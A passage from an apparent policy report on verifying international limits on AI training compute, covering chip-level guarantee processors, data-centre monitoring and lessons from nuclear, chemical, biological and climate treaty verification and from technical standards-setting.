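Petrie and Aarne's preferred design for outside developers puts the guarantee processor in the network card, which connects the accelerator to the rest of the cluster. There it can monitor the data entering and leaving the accelerator, and its designers don't need to know much about the accelerator's internal workings. In principle, a jointly designed guarantee processor could therefore monitor a Huawei chip as well as an Nvidia one.

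Guarantee processors could also combine the operation counts for a run that uses many chips. Each one logs its own accelerator's operations and attaches the log to any data it sends. The receiving processor merges that log with its own, keeping a separate entry for each accelerator. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000, but the separate entries add up to the correct 3,000. For a million accelerators, the log would take up about 30 megabytes.

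A developer might try to import a partly trained model disguised as ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processors would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or had recorded its hash some months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer chaining runs together would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

The scheme assumes that each guarantee processor has a count of the operations its accelerator has done. The processor could read this count from the accelerator's own counters, but then the inspector has to trust the accelerator's manufacturer again. Estimating the count from power use avoids that but is less accurate.

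FlexHEG's designers acknowledge that it still needs much work. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported work on a prototype that would cost less than $5,000 per unit, but were uncertain how secure they could make it. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. They said deployment could take two to four years if the result was easy to add to existing machines.

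If chipmakers had to build FlexHEG into new accelerators, the paper estimates a wait of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer started work, made up of one to four years to change the designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones. If work started in December 2026, the wait would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The hope was for large-scale deployment by 2027, but Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research and development in April 2026.

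### Checking without either side's accelerators

Two of Baker and colleagues' six layers don't rely on the accelerators' own reports: network taps, and analog sensors combined with reruns on a small trusted cluster. These layers make the trust problem much smaller, because two governments can guard the 160 chips of the earlier example's trusted cluster in one room more easily than they can oversee every factory that makes accelerators. The governments would still have to agree on where those chips came from and make sure that the equipment couldn't leak the operator's secrets, a problem nuclear warhead inspectors also face.

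Operators could also add some versions of the sensors and taps to existing data centres, but Baker and colleagues expect that features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. Suppose power readings give the total work of a cluster of 16,000 H100s to within 5 per cent. The operator could then use 800 of them for undeclared work without exceeding the margin. At 40 per cent utilisation, those 800 chips would need about five years for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations. The undeclared chips in twenty such clusters could finish it in about three months if they managed to share the job.

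## What earlier agreements show about the order of standards and treaties

Governments have signed treaties both before and after working out how to verify compliance. In one well-documented case, scientists spent 20 years designing and testing a worldwide monitoring system before states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty has still not entered into force.

### Seismic trials before the nuclear test ban

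An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so anyone checking a test ban needs seismometers and a way to tell the two apart. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the British delegation at a 1958 conference of experts in Geneva proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts around the world. These posts would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to look into the remaining 10 per cent, which Soviet experts put at 20 events a year and American experts at 100.

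States never built that network. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that they banned tests above ground, underwater and in space in 1963, and that the nuclear powers went on testing underground. The experts of 1958 had thought tests in the air and the oceans would be easy to detect, so states banned much of what they could already monitor.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Neither could reliably measure the yield of the other's tests from a distance, because the size of a seismic signal depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because American analysts had calibrated their estimates to the rock in Nevada. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on measurements at each other's test sites. A compute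 cap without an agreed figure for utilisation could cause the same kind of dispute.

Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, had concluded that occasional expert meetings would never produce anything concrete. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a standing Group of Scientific Experts to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. According to North and Stead, in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, the group had to agree unanimously on every report, procedure and format.

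The experts first decided what a station should report. Level I data was a short summary of each signal, with its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. Level II data was mainly the full recording, which a data centre would request only for events of particular interest. This arrangement suited the telex lines of the 1970s, which carried about 80 bits a second. The 500 megabytes that countries reported in the group's 1991 trial would have taken more than a year and a half to send on one such line.

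The first worldwide trial, GSETT-1, ran from October to December 1984 and used the World Meteorological Organization's network to exchange Level I data. The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts had already drafted an operations manual for the data centres. Its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) found that most of the procedures worked. It also recorded that some delegations considered the work "organically linked" to progress on a test ban, while others wanted the group to stick to science. The conference didn't begin negotiating the treaty until 1994.

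#### Four data centres, four answers

GSETT-2 was a much harder test. For 42 days in the spring of 1991, 34 countries sent data from 60 stations to four experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Fewer than 2 per cent of the messages had format errors, according to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), but about a fifth of the 65,000 signal detections arrived late. The centres also failed to match more than half of the reported signals to any event.

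The four centres then disagreed about what had happened. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four, and 60 per cent by at least three. Reconciling their results proved so complex that the experts decided a single centre would be better. Further work on the message format would not have revealed this problem. Rival governments that plan to analyse the same data-centre logs separately would probably have similar trouble.

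The experts had also not yet examined how to tell explosions from earthquakes, although they described the question in their report as crucial for states monitoring a test ban. After fifteen years of work, they had developed a way to exchange seismic data but still could not establish that a state had violated a ban.

Political objections also limited the technical design. North and Stead write that rapid political changes after GSETT-2 removed long-standing objections to sharing continuous recordings in real time. The third trial, GSETT-3, could therefore use a system that governments would previously have refused.

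#### What remained unfinished at signature

Sixty countries took part in GSETT-3, which began full operation in January 1995 with one prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), published weeks before the treaty opened for signature, concluded that the basic design worked. But only 32 of the 50 primary stations and 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations planned for the treaty were taking part, about 41 per cent of the network.

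Some stations that did not meet the group's strict technical specifications still made important contributions. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, found that a mixture of instruments and communication links could work well if they met minimum standards for functions, formats and calibration. So the experts needed some precise standards, but fewer than they had written. Ringdal also reported that recruiting countries was harder and slower than expected, and often depended on money or technical help from another government.

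The experts were still recommending procedures to authenticate the data, which serve roughly the same purpose for a seismic station as attestation does for a chip. North and Stead list message validation and signing among the additions to the prototype centre in July 2000, so states signed the treaty before this part of the system was finished.

Verification always relied on human judgement as well as software. By 2000, analysts at the prototype centre rejected about half of the events that the software proposed, and had to add roughly a tenth of those in the final bulletin. The treaty's data centre calculates characteristics that help to screen events, but governments decide whether an event was an explosion. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* points out that governments may also use their own monitoring as grounds for requesting an on-site inspection.

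#### A working monitoring system without a treaty in force

The Geneva conference could act only by consensus, and its talks ended without consensus on 9 August 1996. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Almost any other treaty with that many ratifications would have entered into force long ago, but 44 named countries must ratify this one first.

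Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the nuclear test ban treaty before it takes effect had still not done so at the end of August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

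The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system works even though the treaty is not in force. CTBTO (2026) reports more than 300 installed and certified facilities. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. It is hard to know how much of that restraint is due to the monitoring, because the largest nuclear powers have also observed a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s. More seismometers wouldn't bring the treaty into force, because the obstacle is that nine governments are unwilling to ratify it.

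### Procedures written into the treaty itself

Negotiators can also write the verification procedures themselves and have states sign them together with the commitment. *Verification for International AI Governance* credits new ways of verifying missiles with widening what the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on towards the end of the Cold War. One result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which the two governments signed with detailed protocols on inspecting and destroying the missiles and a memorandum listing how many each side had and where. They needed no standards body, because only two parties had to follow the procedures.

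Governments did this on a larger scale for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. While negotiating its text, they held trial inspections at their own chemical plants to find out what inspectors could establish without learning trade secrets. Britain also practised at military sites, where the secrets were more sensitive.

The resulting Verification Annex includes rules for "managed access", under which a host may limit what inspectors see but must make every reasonable effort to show compliance by other means. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to some of the rooms, provided that the inspectors choose them at random. A data-centre agreement could borrow much of this, but it could not let the host log off the computers that inspectors need to check.

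The drafters also listed the chemicals and set the quantities above which a plant must be declared. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, for example, has to be declared. But phosgene and other listed chemicals turn up in mixtures, and the drafters left members to decide how dilute a mixture must be to be exempt. Members settled the last of these limits, for some of the more toxic chemicals, in 2009. The convention had been in force for 12 years by then, and countries had been applying different limits.

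The convention worked despite this gap. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared. It has been less effective at ensuring that declarations are complete. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors later found omissions in its declaration. Members may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The trials had shown how to conduct such an inspection, but governments still had to be willing to request one.

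### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bound its members without inspectors, declarations or monitoring. It bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This is a standard in the legal sense, since it names no agent or quantity. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After joining, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

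The convention's members tried to make up for its lack of verification with a voluntary exchange of information. SIPRI found that by 1993 only 58 of more than 130 members had ever taken part, and just 12 had taken part in all seven rounds. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, suggested in *Arms Control* that the convention might need some form of verification to be effective.

#### The VEREX study

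In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. VEREX's *Report* (1993) assessed 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, reading scientific publications, interviews, sampling and permanent on-site monitoring. The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned work from permitted work. A fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, much as the same accelerators can run a weather model or a forbidden training job.

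They also examined five combinations of measures. Some worked better together, since a declaration gives an inspector something to compare with what is on site. But some kept the weaknesses of their parts or made them worse. Adding layers of verification doesn't necessarily fix a blind spot they share.

One paper in the report comes close to Aarne's argument. It described agreed lists of biological agents and quantities as "a prerequisite to the implementation of many potential verification measures", and said such lists were difficult to construct at that stage. That claim covers many measures, but not all of them. An inspector can't check a declaration of dangerous agents until someone has defined which agents count as dangerous, but can interview staff or look around a building without a complete list.

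Canada and the Netherlands reported on a trial inspection at a large vaccine factory, and Britain reported on one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three governments said the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. Other delegations wanted more work on the question before they would agree. Trial inspections at friendly sites can't show what a suspicious inspector from a rival state would learn, or what a host with something to hide could conceal.

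#### The failure of the protocol talks

VEREX concluded overall that some of the measures would strengthen the convention. In 1994 the convention's members set up a new group to draft a legally binding instrument. Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce its mandate, which called for reliable, cost-effective and non-discriminatory measures covering all relevant facilities and activities. The record of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1996) shows that negotiators worked on compliance measures while they were still settling definitions and objective criteria, under different coordinators.

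By 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention had drafted a verification protocol of about 200 pages, with lists of agents and rules for declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in July. The American negotiator argued that the protocol would not detect cheating and would endanger biodefence programmes and business secrets. The talks collapsed, and members have never adopted one.

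Missing standards explain at most part of this failure. The Americans objected that the measures wouldn't work well enough, which is partly a technical complaint, but they objected equally to how much the measures would reveal. A more precise list of agents would not have helped with the second objection.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) started again in 2022 with a working group whose seven topics include compliance and verification (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). Its August 2025 session ended with a procedural report (CBW Events, *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections*, 2025). The convention's ban has been binding for half a century, but its members still haven't agreed on how to verify compliance.

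### Counting emissions after the climate convention

The UN climate convention of 1992 followed a similar order with a better result. It required members to publish inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions, using "comparable methodologies" that they would agree on later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the scientific body that advises them, issued its first inventory guidelines in the mid-1990s and revised them in 1996.

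Most of an inventory comes from a simple calculation:

emissions = activity × emission factor

If a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it reports 24 million tonnes of emissions without having to meter every chimney. The EU's formula similarly estimates training compute from the size of a model and its data. Both methods depend on honest reporting of the inputs.

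The first convention did not need an agreed method because it set no binding limit on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries, and its Article 5 required each of them to have a national system for estimating emissions at least a year before the first limits took effect in 2008. Each country also had to use methods that the IPCC had accepted and the members had approved. If it didn't, reviewers could adjust its figures.

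Article 5 also fixed how to add up different gases. A tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide throughout the first period, even if scientists revised their estimate. For the next period, members raised the figure to 25. If the new figure had applied at once, a country that emitted a million tonnes of methane would have seen its reported emissions rise by the equivalent of 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, even though its actual emissions hadn't changed. A compute agreement could likewise fix the relative weight of 8-bit and 16-bit operations for several years and change it only at a set date.

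Even so, governments accepted Kyoto's limits before they had finished the rules. They spent another four years arguing about how much credit to give for forests, and for some countries the credit was large enough to change how demanding their limits were. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Both countries continued to produce inventories because the 1992 convention still required its members to report.

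### Equipment that both sides must trust

Inspectors of nuclear warheads face a problem similar to the one that manufacturers' signing keys create for chips. They need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead or part of one, but a detailed measurement would reveal how the host country designs its weapons. Equipment called an information barrier takes the measurement, keeps it hidden and displays only a simple answer, such as a green or red light.

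The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. The host would place a closed container beside radiation detectors. A computer inside the barrier would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether the amount of plutonium exceeded an agreed threshold. Inspectors would see only whether the container had passed.

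The host and the inspector need different assurances about this device. The host has to **certify** it, which means confirming that it is safe and leaks no secrets through its display, cables or a hidden transmitter. The inspector has to **authenticate** it, which means confirming that the green light comes from a real measurement and that nobody has built in a way to fake it.

These two checks conflict because each side wants to examine the equipment after the other has handled it, the host in case the inspector has added a transmitter, and the inspector in case the host has added a switch that turns the light green. Once the device has measured a real weapon component, it may still hold classified data, so the host won't let the inspector take it home, and the inspector never gets to examine the device that produced the result.

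Engineers can reduce the problem by building several identical copies of the measuring device. With ten copies, the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine away to dismantle. If the host has tampered with one beforehand, there is a 90 per cent chance that it is one of those nine. This doesn't protect against tampering after the choice, so the inspector also needs seals and surveillance, and has to test the chosen device on an object whose contents both sides know.

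Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. In one exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state dismantling a warhead and Britain sending the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon. Engineers from both countries also designed an information barrier together, and kept it simple so that each side could examine all of it. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain is not allowed to help it learn to make them, so the barrier had to protect against the spread of weapons knowledge as well as ordinary spying.

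Neither project fully solved how to authenticate equipment that stays in the host's hands, and neither settled what a passing result proves. A lump of weapons-grade plutonium of the right mass would pass the Trilateral Initiative's tests even if it had never been part of a warhead. Comparing each object with a reference warhead would be stricter, but inspectors would need to know that the reference is real.

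The Trilateral Initiative also drafted a model agreement for using the equipment, but neither the United States nor Russia placed any material under it. States have since considered returning to the approach that produced the seismic network, and the United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) covers discussions of a scientific and technical expert group for nuclear disarmament verification.

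The audit room in the MIRI design is an information barrier for computing, so the operator would have to certify it and the inspectors would have to authenticate it. Engineers from friendly countries found this difficult even for radiation detectors, which are far simpler than AI servers.

### The cases compared

| Agreement or project | Specified before signature | Left until afterwards | What followed |
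|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Station network, data formats and a prototype data centre | Most of the stations, data authentication, final manuals | Monitoring works; the treaty is not in force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Missile data, inspection and destruction procedures | Practical details of inspections | Both sides destroyed the missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
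| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Lists of chemicals, quantities, inspection rules | Manuals, equipment and limits for mixtures | Members destroyed their declared stockpiles; Syria's declaration was incomplete |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A general ban | All verification | Soviet cheating; no protocol |
| Climate convention, 1992, and Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | A duty to report, then limits and a counting method | Inventory methods after 1992; forest rules after 1997 | Regular inventories; some countries refused or left the limits |
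| Trilateral Initiative and UK-Norway exercises | Prototype equipment and procedures | No agreement to use them followed | Authentication remains unsolved |

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can make a binding agreement without technical standards, but such an agreement may be worth little. The two agreements that led states to destroy weapons under inspection had detailed procedures when they were signed, although the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention left some technical limits open for years.

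Six cases can't establish that one order works better than another. They are also well known and were chosen with their outcomes already known, so less famous treaties might show a different pattern. Politics could explain much of what happened. The end of the Cold War made governments more willing to share seismic data and accept inspectors, so a treaty with good technical preparation may have succeeded because its members already wanted it to.

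The pace of change in AI hardware is another reason for caution. Over its 20 years of work, the Group of Scientific Experts revised its methods as satellite links replaced telex, but earthquakes and explosions themselves did not change. A 20-year process for AI that began now would finish in 2046, after ten or more generations of accelerators. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) warns that standards tied to one AI system architecture may not stay useful for long.

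A compute agreement would also cover a less familiar subject than earlier agreements did. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers agreements to share AI knowledge or resources about as verifiable as earlier deals over similarly sensitive technologies, such as civilian nuclear energy. It treats rules about what data centres may compute differently, because a state has to prove something about calculations that its rivals can't observe. It judges these rules unverifiable today but expects that five years of serious effort could make them verifiable.

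## Must standards come before a binding agreement?

People who want standards first may mean that governments can't bind anyone to a compute limit without standards, that nobody could verify such a limit without them, or only that standards make a deal easier to reach. Aarne's remark that agreements need precise standards could support any of these readings. The evidence for the three claims differs a great deal.

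### Binding agreements without standards

An agreement can be binding before standards exist. A treaty binds a state because the state consents to it, and a law binds a company because a legislature passed it. The EU's compute threshold was law for almost a year before the European Commission explained how to count compute, and the American testing rule for H200 chips took effect without a test method. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its members for half a century without a list of agents.

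Such rules can bind in name only if each party is free to interpret them to suit itself. This is a fair criticism of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it applies less to EU law, which a court interprets, or to the H200 rule, which a government agency interprets.

### Verification without standards

The naval treaties signed in Washington and London between the world wars limited large warships without inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that spies and newspapers could check compliance because a battleship took years to build and usually stood in the open. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that investigating the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". Spies could miss a small excess of tonnage, but governments didn't think a small excess mattered much.

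The treaties still had to define a ship's weight. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and its drafters wrote the definition into the text without involving a standards body. The weight included ammunition and stores but not fuel.

A compute agreement would need the same kind of shared definition. If machines do the measuring, both sides would also need to use the same data formats. But two governments can write a protocol for their own use, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles. They don't have to publish it or make it suit anyone else. So verifying an agreement requires standards only in the sense of a specification the parties share, which doesn't have to come from ISO or the IETF.

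### What standards make easier

It helps to settle definitions before any party has been accused, because negotiators don't yet know which of them a counting rule will favour. In the earlier example, a training run of 5.5 × 10^25 operations fell to 4.2 × 10^25 if repeated calculations didn't count. If negotiators had to choose the rule after an inspector found a suspicious run, they would know which side it favoured.

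A published standard also saves work when many companies are involved. If five chipmakers each use their own format and ten verifiers need to read all of them, engineers must maintain 50 pieces of software. With a common format they need 15, one for each chipmaker and one for each verifier. With two chipmakers and two verifiers, however, the number is four either way, so a treaty between two governments gains much less from a common format than the cloud industry does.

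Chipmakers also need to know what to build. A company has little reason to add a protected operation counter to its chips until it knows which operations to count, and if it guesses wrong, it may have to wait for the next chip generation to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to start writing the standard early, but not to postpone commitments that governments can already check by other means.

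The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point about domestic rules. It says the obligations listed in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework are really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". Third-party audits and comparable transparency reports are among the obligations that have such prerequisites.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

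A state can always prove that it is keeping an arms agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states usually refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that could help their own government in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main reason arms control is so rare.

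In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. If neither side discounts the future much, the condition is roughly:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects one that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the value that the deal creates for the two states together, G is how much more the cheating state gains from succeeding than from being caught, and k is the cost of the programme. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right-hand side is 5, so τ must be at least 0.44.

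Monitoring also has an upper limit, because more openness exposes more secrets. Above some detection rate, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If that rate is 60 per cent, the two states can agree on any rate between 44 and 60 per cent. If it is 30 per cent, no rate works, however precisely they draft the text.

The basic model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might face punishment even if it complied. The omission is serious for compute because chips can fail attestation for innocent reasons.

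#### Aircraft, palaces and a missile factory

The governments that limited battleships between the wars could not agree on limits for aircraft. A factory that made civilian planes could switch to military ones, so the limits would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Large AI data centres, like battleships, are big and slow to build, so satellites can help to find them. But like aircraft factories, they can do both civilian and security work. The same accelerators can serve a bank and an intelligence agency, and an inspector who checks one job may learn about the other.

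Coe and Vaynman use Iraq in the 1990s as an example of a severe trade-off. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office responsible for hiding his weapons programmes, but the same office protected him from assassination and coups. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it had weapons to hide.

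Negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty went better. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military was exaggerating the danger of inspections.

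A narrow protocol could do for a data centre what that sensor did for the factory. It would define one question, such as whether a training run stayed below the cap, and let only the answer and the evidence needed to trust it leave the building. In the model, this raises the upper limit on monitoring without making detection worse. The inspected side's engineers would need a precise specification to check that the equipment revealed nothing else.

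This is probably the best argument for precise standards in a treaty between rivals. But the American negotiators designed their sensor during the talks, for one kind of factory, so the example is better evidence for doing technical work alongside a negotiation than for waiting for a general standard. Coe and Vaynman also rely on a few well-documented cases, chosen for variety, and other political causes could explain some of the outcomes. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to make an agreement enforceable.

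A third party could do the monitoring and report only whether each state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle, but each state would have to believe that its rival hadn't infiltrated the monitor.

### The case against waiting

*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify many AI agreements today, some of them with existing hardware. Aarne is among its 27 authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it. The study makes some deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses of AI.

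This finding is weaker evidence against waiting than it seems. The agreements that states could verify now are mainly about sharing knowledge, sharing chips or pooling resources for a common project. Rules on data-centre computations would still need the five years of work mentioned earlier, and even then the study's answer is only "Maybe" for detecting and responding to emergencies in those computations. One scheme for the data-centre rules would need special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for private computations, and a standard wouldn't supply either.

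Human inspections can start now because they require a list of chips and a right of entry, but no new message format. The study lists gradual implementation as a best practice for verification, so states could begin with inspections and add digital checks later.

#### Mistakes, incumbents and delay

An early standard can lock in a flawed design. The first Wi-Fi standard, published in 1997, included an encryption method called WEP, which researchers broke in 2001. The full replacement arrived in 2004, and much of the older equipment couldn't run it. If a treaty required a particular meter in every accelerator and somebody found a similar flaw in it, owners might have to replace hardware worth billions of dollars.

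Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, worries that premature pressure to follow even voluntary standards could obstruct progress. But he thinks research alone could take decades to produce mature practices. He suggests that AI companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Critics should then look at how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it left open. This approach suits a company's safety policy, which the company can change in a week, much better than a circuit in a chip, which is harder to change.

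A standard can also favour the company that already meets it. If an agreement required the certificates and evidence formats used by Nvidia's current GPUs, Nvidia would comply immediately, while its competitors might need a new generation of chips.

Waiting for a standard helps anyone who opposes the rule. The American chip industry asked Congress for a standardisation review before any legislation on chip security. Companies also supply many of the engineers who write standards, so a company that benefits from delay may be able to slow the standard down.

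Supporters of standards can answer most of these objections. A standard can specify a result, such as a count accurate to within 2 per cent, and let each manufacturer decide how to achieve it. That leaves room for competitors and later improvements, although somebody has to devise a test that is fair to different designs. Drafters can also concentrate on the messages between machines, which change more slowly than the machines do. For example, Nvidia kept SPDM when it moved from Hopper to Blackwell.

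Legislators can address delays in standards-writing by setting a deadline and specifying what happens if the engineers miss it. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself if the European standards organisations don't deliver the standards it requested.

### How a standard becomes binding

Technical standards are voluntary until a law, treaty, licence or contract requires people to follow them.

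A law can refer to a standard by name. America's FIPS 140-3, for example, refers to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. Because it names the edition, ISO can't change American requirements by revising the standard, but the requirements also stay outdated until an American official updates them. The EU often uses a softer method, in which the law presumes that a company complies if it follows a recognised European standard but lets the company try to prove compliance another way.

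A treaty can put technical details in an annex that is easier to amend than the main text. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to an annex needs a recommendation from the organisation's Executive Council. If no member objects within 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the organisation announces its approval. If any member objects, the change goes to the full conference. In October 2018, after the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury that year, three members proposed adding such nerve agents to the convention's list. Additions took effect in June 2020, about 20 months later.

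The drafters excluded the rules for challenge inspections from this shortcut. A compute treaty could follow the same pattern by putting log formats and the weight given to 8-bit operations in an annex, and keeping inspectors' right of entry in the main text. Negotiators would have to be careful about which provisions they classed as technical, since changing the weight of an 8-bit operation could double or halve a developer's compute total.

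Licence conditions are quicker because one agency can write them. The Commerce Department could require a particular location protocol for the next shipment of chips and a better one a year later. But licences work only while the other party needs something from the government that issues them.

Contracts can spread a standard without government involvement. Payment card companies wrote the PCI DSS security standard, and shops follow it because their agreements with banks require it. A cloud company could make attestation a condition of renting its accelerators, but its contracts wouldn't bind competitors that rent out chips without requiring attestation.

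Whichever route they choose, the parties need conformity assessment to show that a product or site meets the standard. Some of it already exists. ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies. American and Chinese accreditation bodies also take part in an international arrangement for recognising each other's accreditation of ordinary laboratories, but the United States still excluded Chinese-controlled laboratories from its H200 tests.

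#### What trade rules add

World Trade Organization rules would apply if a government required every accelerator sold in its market to have a feature such as a tamper-resistant meter. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a compulsory product requirement must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as national security. If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, the government must base its rule on that standard unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. Where appropriate, the government must also specify performance instead of design.

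WTO members can regulate without waiting for an international standard, but if one exists, it limits their choices. If there is none, a government has to notify other members of a draft rule that could significantly affect trade and consider their comments. Except in an emergency, it should normally leave at least six months between publishing the rule and applying it.

WTO rules also give an ISO or ITU standard an advantage over Nvidia's format or a private protocol between the United States and China, because a standard counts as international only if the body that issues it is open to all WTO members. Export controls raise different trade questions, and governments usually defend them on security grounds. Enforcement of WTO rules has weakened because the WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019.

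### Drafting times and chip generations

According to ISO, a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The IETF formed its attestation working group in 2019 and published the Entity Attestation Token in April 2025. Nvidia introduced its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPU generations in those six years. FIPS 140-3, approved in 2019, replaced a version from 2001.

The delay becomes much longer if each step has to wait for the one before it. A three-year standards process that began in December 2026 would end in December 2029. Petrie and Aarne allow 3.7 to 7.9 years for building FlexHEG into new accelerators, so manufacturers who waited for the standard would finish between the second half of 2033 and late 2037. Engineers could save up to three years by designing the chips while the standard is being written, but they might have to redo some of the work.

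A regulator with authority over its own market can move faster, as the European Commission did with its method for counting training compute. A method for calculating a number is also easier to finish than a circuit that records that number securely.

### Commitments made without a common standard

#### G42's assurance framework

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced plans in February 2026 to develop a framework for securing the advanced American chips in its data centres. According to Combs, in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that the framework was voluntary and would use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications". Helberg said it could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody had improper access to G42's clusters.

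A few months earlier, Washington had approved the sale of Nvidia's most powerful chips to the United Arab Emirates, so G42 had a commercial reason to reassure American officials. Those officials would see the system's results, but Combs names no outside inspector or specification. "Cryptographic tracking" could mean timed location checks or a signed list of serial numbers.

The Commerce Department could make the promise binding by writing it into G42's export licences. It would then have to decide what the tracking must show and how much the United States may learn about G42's customers. Both questions are easier to settle between partners than between the United States and China.

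#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as corporate self-policing.

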